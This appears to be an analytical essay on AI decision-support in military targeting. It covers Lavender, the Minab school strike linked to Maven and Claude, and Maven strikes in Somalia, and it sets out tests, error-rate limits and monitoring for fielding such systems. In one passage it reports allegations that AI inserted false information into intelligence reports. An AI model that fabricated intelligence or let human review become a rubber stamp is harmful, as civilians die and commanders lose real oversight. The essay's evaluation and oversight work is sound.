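If the 90 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no such link. The sample gives little indication of how serious the other errors were. Someone had to decide what counted as a link, and sources told Abraham that the training data included some civil-defence workers. The accuracy also depended on the threshold, which officers reportedly lowered when they wanted more targets.

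Checking for a man's voice can catch one kind of mistake, such as a woman using a phone that the software had assigned to a militant, but it cannot catch a policeman or a brother using the same phone. A person was in the loop, but the check they were given could not detect most of the possible errors.

The list was short enough for reviewers to spend more time on each person. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes 206 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take about 3,080 hours, which 20 reviewers could complete in 19 or 20 eight-hour shifts. Five minutes may be far too short for a decision to kill someone at home, but 100 reviewers could have spent an hour on each person and finished in about 46 shifts, and the war lasted much longer than that. Commanders could have allowed slower reviews by accepting fewer strikes in the first weeks or assigning more staff.

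The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told The Guardian in 2024 that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces may attack. It said that analysts must examine each target independently under the law and its own directives, and denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

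The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to, because a database that ranks people can become a target list if officers use it as one, whatever the directives require. The New York Times reported in December 2024, based on interviews with soldiers and officials, that an order at the start of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. This supports Abraham's account of looser rules but does not confirm the 20-second reviews.

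If Abraham's sources are right, the main failure was people's decisions about thresholds, acceptable harm and how little to check, and uncertain data made the effects worse. The system's logs would have shown 20-second reviews, almost no rejections and unopened files, so supervisors could have seen in the first week that approval had become a formality. If the military is right, the same logs would show analysts consulting other sources and rejecting names.

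### The school in Minab

The building that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab had stood in the same place for years when it was struck on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds.

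Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 73 boys, 47 girls and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Human Rights Watch cites a toll of at least 175, which Iranian authorities gave The New York Times. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but it and the other Iranian counts come from one side in the war.

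Commercial satellite images show how the site changed. The school building once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, painted walls and play markings. *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a December 2025 image that shows people in front of the building. The school also had its own website.

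The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although an initial military inquiry found that its forces were probably responsible. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces were responsible and that the attack was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the forces had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

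How the school came to be on the target list is much less certain. In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the full inquiry's report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report was still unreleased in late November. The details come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other outlets.

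By their account, the error began in a database. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main database staff use to build target lists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without changing its record, so it remained listed as a military site.

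After negotiations collapsed, staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, says analysts first updated the records of mobile targets and of sites that most threatened American forces. They turned to fixed sites later and had not reached all of them when the bombing began.

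That order makes sense if the only worry is that a target may move or shoot back, but a building's purpose can also change. Staff are most likely to go ten years without updating a record when it describes a fixed site. The longer time available before a strike on a building helps only if somebody uses it to check the building.

CNN's sources also said that the targeting system displayed warnings that some records were out of date and needed checking. A senior officer had to approve such a target before it could go on the list. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that, according to two of the sources, commanders approved some of these targets anyway for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the school strike. Requiring a senior officer's approval is usually a strong safeguard, but if this account is right,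 the officer responsible was also under pressure to produce the list.

The next step was Maven, which officials told Bloomberg had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. They said the school, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard site, was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model then built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets that day, but no published account shows what it did with the Minab record.

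Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Paro and Yirak report in *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate* that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate. The company's position and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as its contract requires while its users rely on it for a check it was never meant to make. An evaluator could have discovered this mismatch by asking ten users what Maven would do with a ten-year-old record and then testing it on one.

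Later reviewers did not correct the label either. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in it stayed high as the file passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. They may all have relied on the same record, and a lawyer can check whether a building listed as a naval headquarters is a lawful target without learning that it is a school.

The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory. They include mapping where civilians live and gather, which might have revealed the school, but officials told Bloomberg that this was uncertain. Staff could also use an optional procedure to check the intelligence behind a target, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone did.

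The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from 2018 showed the school's pitch and painted walls. The imagery may have been older than reported, which would be a data failure, or it may have shown the school without anyone recognising it, which would be a human failure.

The UN mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials' account of an old label doesn't mention a commander. If the mission is right, somebody may have looked at the site recently without noticing what it was.

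On the available evidence, the failure began in the data, and the pace of work and staffing stopped people from correcting it. Nothing published suggests that an image-recognition model mistook a school for a naval base, so a more accurate model would not necessarily have prevented the strike. Military Times reports that former officials who spoke to Semafor similarly blamed people rather than AI. The software could still have contributed, because a tool that processes a target list in minutes also removes hours in which someone might have looked at a picture.

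Rechecking the sites would have been a large but manageable job. If analysts had spent half an hour on each of 3,000 fixed targets, studying a recent satellite image and searching for the address online, the work would have taken 1,500 hours, or 30 hours for each of 50 analysts. It might have taken several times as long in practice, and some sites would have needed a specialist. But commanders could have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

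There were also warnings long before the war. The Decoder reports that some target records used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and that Congress's auditors pointed to deficiencies in the system in 2020. A small sample would have shown how much the age of the records mattered. If 5 percent of the fixed sites had changed their use, a fresh check of 50 chosen at random would have had a 92 percent chance of finding at least one.

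### Early Maven strikes in Syria, Iraq and Somalia

The American military seldom discloses whether AI contributed to a particular strike, which makes it hard to learn from the strikes that went wrong. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, describes one such strike, during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State's leader in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

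If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. This happened at night and close to a raid, when most surveillance was directed at the compound. A test that counted only correctly detected vehicles would have scored this as a success.

According to Airwars, the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty in Iraq from the Maven-supported strikes of February 2024. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Up to three civilians were reported killed. Neither figure shows whether the software, the human check or the blast was responsible.

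Shabibi's main study looks for a pattern across many strikes. Maven's image-recognition software reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017, and he compared civilian harm from alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
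| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise came from the increase in strikes. Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If they had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

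The change in the share of harmful strikes could also be due to chance. If the fractions correspond to roughly 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. Deaths per strike are even less certain, because one very deadly strike can shift the average.

A bigger difficulty is that the rules changed at almost the same time. In 2017 the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command and required less certainty about civilian casualties. Those changes could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike without any software.

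Maven may also have played little part in many of the later strikes. The number it aided is classified, and by Manson's account analysts there soon gave up on its flickering labels. If it aided 15 of the 153 strikes, for example, it could hardly account for the whole change. But faster detection may have made it easier to carry out more strikes, and some of the deaths from the additional strikes would then be attributable to Maven.

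The count of deaths is uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with reasonably good evidence, while American forces have confirmed five. The study's minimum for four years is 104, which is higher than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign, so the study appears to include reports with weaker support. Including them need not bias the comparison if the reports were equally reliable in both periods, but local reporting may have changed as the strikes increased.

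Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published by The Intercept, concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion and count against any claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer. They cannot show that Maven made the strikes more dangerous, because any failure could lie in the software, the looser rules or both.

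The military could use its own records to make a better comparison, starting after the rules changed and matching strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, by area and type of target. The best sign available at the time was probably the analysts' decision to stop using the algorithms. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Somalia was a poor place to find out whether the software protected civilians, although the looser conditions may have made it easy to try new software there.

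## Deciding whether a system is ready to field

Before fielding a system, which means putting it into operational use, an armed force can test whether the software protects civilians by running it and its future users through cases whose right answers the force already knows. The force should write down before the test which results would keep the system out of service, because a unit that has waited two years for new software can find reasons to accept a poor score.

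### People alone, software alone, and both

The test should compare people alone, software alone and the two together on the same cases. Half the crews should start with the software, to avoid the practice effect that weakened the Air Force's first DASH trial. No crew should judge the same picture twice, and whoever scores the answers should not know which crew or program gave them.

Suppose the staff at the port test a program on 600 recorded trucks, 300 of them launchers and 300 not. Some crews get five minutes per truck and others get 30 seconds. The results here are invented:

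| | Other trucks accepted as launchers (of 300) | Launchers missed (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, five minutes | 15 | 30 |
| People alone, 30 seconds | 60 | 75 |
| Software alone | 36 | 15 |
| Team, five minutes | 6 | 24 |
| Team, 30 seconds | 33 | 18 |

With five minutes, the team accepts fewer wrong trucks than people or software alone. With 30 seconds, it accepts 33, compared with 36 for the software alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers still press the button at that pace, but they add almost nothing to accuracy. An evaluator who left out the software-alone run would see only that errors at 30 seconds fell from 60 for people alone to 33 for the team, and might recommend the system for use at that pace.

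Forces usually buy such software to go faster, so they should also compare how they work now with how they will work afterwards. Moving from people alone at five minutes a truck to the team at 30 seconds raises wrong acceptances from 15 to 33 in every 300. Each reviewer also gets through ten times as many trucks, so with the same mix of trucks there are 22 times as many wrong acceptances an hour.

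### Cases that resemble a bad night

The test set needs cases that include the difficulties found in war, because six hundred clear pictures of parked trucks would test very little.

To test how stale data is handled, the evaluator can leave 50 records known to be out of date in a copy of the database, such as one listing a barracks that is now a clinic. The evaluator then counts how many reach the commander and notes who caught the others, and how. If reviewers catch only the sites where they happen to open a recent picture, the system needs to show them that picture automatically.

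To test the software in bad weather, the evaluator should show it the same places in snow, dust and cloud. The evaluator should also check whether the software's scores drop when its accuracy does.

Testing against deception requires a team that plays the enemy and is allowed to put pipes on trucks, hide launchers under tarpaulins and set out decoys. The team should get a second attempt after seeing what fooled the software, because a real enemy will also learn from what works. Testers should also plant some mundane errors, such as a correct label attached to the wrong street address.

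The evaluator should then make the system fail on purpose, for example by cutting the radio link, freezing the map for ten minutes or loading last month's database, and time how long the staff take to notice. A frozen map can be hard to spot because it looks much like the map on a quiet night. Next, the staff should try to carry on by hand. If a cell handles 240 files an hour with the software and 20 without it, the commander needs a rule for the other 220 that doesn't allow approving them without review.

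For every decision, the evaluator should record the type of error, the time spent, what the reviewer opened and whether the reviewer changed an earlier answer. The evaluator should also record missed launchers. The share of nominations that reviewers reject is especially easy to collect. If 10 percent of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject 2 percent, they have let through at least eight of every ten errors, even if every rejection was right.

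Pooling results across test conditions can hide a serious weakness. Six errors in 300 trials is an error rate of 2 percent, but if all six came from the 60 trials in snow, the rate in snow is 10 percent.

### How many trials are enough

An error-free test is stronger evidence of a low error rate when it covers more decisions. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent would get through a 300-decision test without a mistake about one time in 20. Each decision would have a 99 percent chance of being right, so the chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

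At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or ten errors a day at 1,000 decisions a day. For longer tests with no errors, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors at 1,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
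| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But a single error in the 300 trials raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. If the 300 pictures show 30 trucks from ten angles each, a program that recognises a truck from one angle will probably recognise it from the others, so the test may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would.

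The count should include only trials in which the mistake in question was possible. A reviewer can approve a wrong nomination only when one appears, so if one nomination in ten is wrong, 300 nominations provide only 30 trials that count. Reviewers who catch all 30 errors could still miss nearly a tenth of errors over the long run.

The evaluator could get 300 wrong nominations from a set of only 600 by making half of them wrong, but reviewers who reject every second file will be more suspicious than on an ordinary shift. At the realistic rate of one in ten, the test needs 3,000 nominations. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 250 hours, or about three working days for each of ten reviewers, which is a small effort for testing a system that may be used to choose whom an army attacks.

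### Results that should stop fielding

Suppose the commander, after taking legal advice, decides that reviewers may accept no more than 5 percent of wrong trucks, and applies this limit to the highest plausible rate rather than the observed one. In the invented results, the team with five minutes per truck accepted 6 of 300 wrong trucks. That is 2 percent, with a highest plausible rate of just under 4 percent, so the team passes. With 30 seconds per truck, it accepted 11 percent and fails. The force may then field the system at up to 12 trucks an hour for each reviewer. To go faster, it would have to test a time in between, such as two minutes per truck.

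That 5 percent is a limit for judging the system, and meeting it does not make any particular strike lawful.

Some failures are bad enough to stop fielding at any tempo:

- the team accepts more wrong targets than people alone do in the same time
- a lost link, a frozen feed or a crash can lead to a strike
- out-of-date records reach the commander with nothing to mark them as old
- an investigator cannot tell from the logs why someone approved a target

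Some problems call for a slower pace or narrower use. If errors rise in the last two hours of a shift, the unit can shorten shifts. If one lawyer is busy 99 percent of the time, the permitted tempo has to fall until a second lawyer arrives. A system that fails only in snow might be acceptable in summer, provided someone is responsible for switching it off before winter.

### What the rules require

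American policy already requires much of this for weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing against enemies who adapt, and retesting after changes. Weapons must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get the operator's input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are among those exempt from the review, but they still need testing.

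The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. It also sets no error rate or minimum review time. Its definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so an evaluator can count a reviewer's approval of a wrong label as a system failure.

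But the directive applies only to weapon systems. It covers weapons whose software finds possible targets and presents them to an operator to choose from, and it calls these weapons semi-autonomous. The same software probably falls outside the directive when it runs on a staff officer's screen with no weapon attached. If so, the Pentagon could field the Maven Smart System without doing any of the tests the directive requires.

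A revision could close this gap. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been made public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* urges the Pentagon to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs force without further human action. That would cover a system that sends out strike orders by itself, but not a program that only recommends strikes if a person has to approve each one. Tan (2026) pointed out in July, well before the deadline, that the definitions were in dispute, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

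NSPM-11 covers more than the directive does. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, AI used for national security must be reliable and controllable, and agencies must test it for security and reliability. These requirements include decision support. Their practical effect will depend on rules that agencies have yet to write.

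The Pentagon's AI strategy also covers decision support, but it focuses mainly on speed. In that January memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department, orders work on AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Officials must report how fast they deploy systems and how much people use them. They must also measure "mission impact", which could include mistakes, but the memorandum does not require an error rate.

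In April 2026 the US military revised its joint targeting manual. The new text, which Bloomberg obtained, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also adds material on reducing civilian harm, and calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

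British policy covers more systems. JSP 936, a policy on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to military AI in general, so it covers programs that recommend targets as well as drones. It requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI, assess ethical risks, and test and monitor systems throughout their lives. Like the American directive, it leaves project teams to decide how many errors are acceptable.

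Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges member states, including Britain, to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method". A cautious government would review such software anyway, because it can change who gets attacked as much as a new missile does.

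Once a system is in use, the law of war governs each attack, whatever software the attacker used. According to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), that law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI may be used.

The UN talks in Geneva are unlikely to fill the gap for decision support soon. They concern autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus. A conference that ended on 21 November gave government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome. It had wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding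 agreement immediately and cited the support of 163 states in a UN committee the month before. Around 100 countries at the conference backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Evaluators of decision-support software can therefore cite some general duties, and British evaluators can cite more than American ones. None of these rules sets a limit on how many wrong nominations a reviewer may miss.

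### The dispute over testing time

Officials who want to field AI faster can make their best case for drone defence. If soldiers are dying because nobody can stop the drones, a six-month safety review will lead to more deaths, even if no reviewer is held responsible for them.

A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials will give temporary approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and should finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. The memo also counts delivery as success only once operators have the training and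 permissions to use a system lawfully and safely. These rules seem sensible for shooting down drones, but it doesn't follow that they should apply to a program that chooses buildings as targets.

CSIS argues more broadly that waiting is a disadvantage because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. It recommends experimenting more in training and exercises, and systematically evaluating where the software fails, so that a force learns quickly through testing.

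Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Pressing an approval button does not prove that the person controlled the decision. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, but nobody from the Pentagon, so the panel was not balanced. Anyone can still check its point about approval by comparing the human-machine team with the software alone at the intended pace.

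Three senior Democratic senators also asked that month for investigations by inspectors general. Their letter cited reports that the Minab strike used old location data. It also cited reports of an aborted operation to intercept a target, in which AI had allegedly added false information to intelligence reports. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

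Views within the military differ. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit. But he said that people must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Testing is the obvious way to build that confidence.

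How long to test a system depends on how much harm the delay would do. To take invented numbers, suppose a new defence against drones would save two lives a month, and another month of testing has a 10 percent chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise kill 12 people. The testing would save 1.2 lives on average, but two people would die for lack of the defence, so the force should field the system now and keep testing it. For a program that lists fixed buildings, a month's delay might do almost no harm because staff can go on building lists the old way. If the testing had the same 10 percent chance of exposing a fault that would kill a hundred people, it would save ten lives on average. The officials and the witnesses may disagree less than it seems, because one side is mostly thinking of systems like the first and the other of systems like the second.

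Testing can also be made faster, though both sides tend to talk as if the length of a test were fixed. In the earlier example, the reviewing took three working days. Most of the delay is likely to come from collecting cases with known answers, getting permission to use secret images and waiting in the queue. The strategy's orders to open up military data could shorten that delay considerably, and would do more for safety than waiving the test.

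A force can also run new software in the background during real operations. The software nominates targets, nobody acts on the nominations, and analysts later compare them with what the staff found. Delaying fielding does less harm this way, because the force meanwhile gathers evidence on real data in real weather without putting anyone at extra risk. However, this tests only the software, because reviewers who never see its output can't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

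### Checks after fielding

The approval covers one version of the software, used at one pace against one enemy, and all of these will change. The directive therefore requires monitoring of autonomous weapons for changes in their data, surroundings and use. Decision-support software needs the same monitoring, whether or not it is required.

The simplest check is to have a second team re-examine a random sample of decisions. Suppose a unit makes 1,000 decisions a day, 1 percent of them wrong, and rechecks 50 a day. At that error rate, the sample would contain three or more errors only about once in 72 days, so three is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the error rate jumps to 5 percent, the sample will contain at least three errors on 46 percent of days, and the alarm will go off after about two days on average. By then the unit will have made roughly a hundred wrong decisions. If it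 rechecked only 50 decisions a week, the alarm would take about two weeks to go off, and the unit would have made more than 700 wrong decisions.

A sample can reveal that something is wrong, but finding the cause takes logs. For each nomination, the log should keep:

- the image or report, with its date
- the version of the software and the score it gave
- the alternatives on the screen
- what the reviewer opened, and for how long
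- the decision and the reason for it

The unit can test its logs by giving the records of ten old cases to an officer who had no part in them and asking the officer to explain what happened in each. If the officer cannot work out why someone approved a target, an investigator will not be able to after a disaster either.

Pentagon rules in force since September 2026 require teams that use AI to write or test software to keep a record of the models, versions and main datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. The records would help explain how a faulty program was produced, but they would not show what a reviewer saw at a given moment.

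The age at which data triggers a warning should depend on how quickly the facts change. If 2 percent of buildings change their use each year, about 18 percent of ten-year-old records will be wrong about a building's use. To keep the share of wrong records below 1 percent, staff would have to recheck each building about every six months. For a truck, the limit might be ten minutes. A warning that a hurried officer can dismiss is weak protection, as Minab suggests. The system should therefore keep an overdue target off the list until someone records a fresh check, and supervisors should see how often officers override the block.

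The software can enforce the tempo limit too. If a reviewer was cleared in testing for 12 trucks an hour, the software can hold the 13th or send it to another reviewer. Commanders will sometimes need to exceed the limit, for instance when rockets are landing on their own troops, and they should have to record why. If they exceed it every day, the unit is working at a pace that nobody has tested.

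Updates are harder to manage because they may come often. Under the January strategy, the military should receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A new model can have the same error rate as the old one and still make different mistakes. Suppose each model gets 50 of 1,000 stored cases wrong, but only 20 of those cases are the same. The new model then gets 30 cases wrong that the old one got right. Reviewers who have learned to distrust the old model's judgment of cranes, for example, have no reason to expect these new errors.

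Running a new model on the stored cases may take only minutes, so there is no good reason to skip it. Reviewers can then check the cases where the answer changed, mixed with a random sample of the others. If the changes are large, they should repeat the full test. Evaluators need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers will tune the software to pass the test.

None of these checks detects a mistake that the software, the reviewer and the second team all share. If all three rely on the same outdated record, the error may emerge only after the strike, when somebody reports who died. Staff who collect and investigate such reports therefore provide evidence that no test set contains.

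The Pentagon has been losing those staff. The DoD Inspector General (2026), its internal watchdog, evaluated a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. Officials then proposed major changes to the programme. The secretary announced no decision, but parts of the department acted as if there had been one. They stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to start operating that October, the steering committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. By the end of September 2025 the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

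The inspector general's report of 13 May 2026 warns that the department may fail to comply with its policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Military officials also told the inspectors that the cuts increased the risk to missions and American personnel. The under secretary for policy rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, so the matter remained unresolved.

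On the day the report came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the United States could have used the abandoned database to do so. A former chief of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre said the report was a "whitewash" that played down how much of the work had been lost.

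Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), which reported in August that the department might restore part of it. Even a small team could match each credible report of civilian harm with the log of the strike. Evaluators could then see which errors had passed every earlier check and add those cases to the next test.
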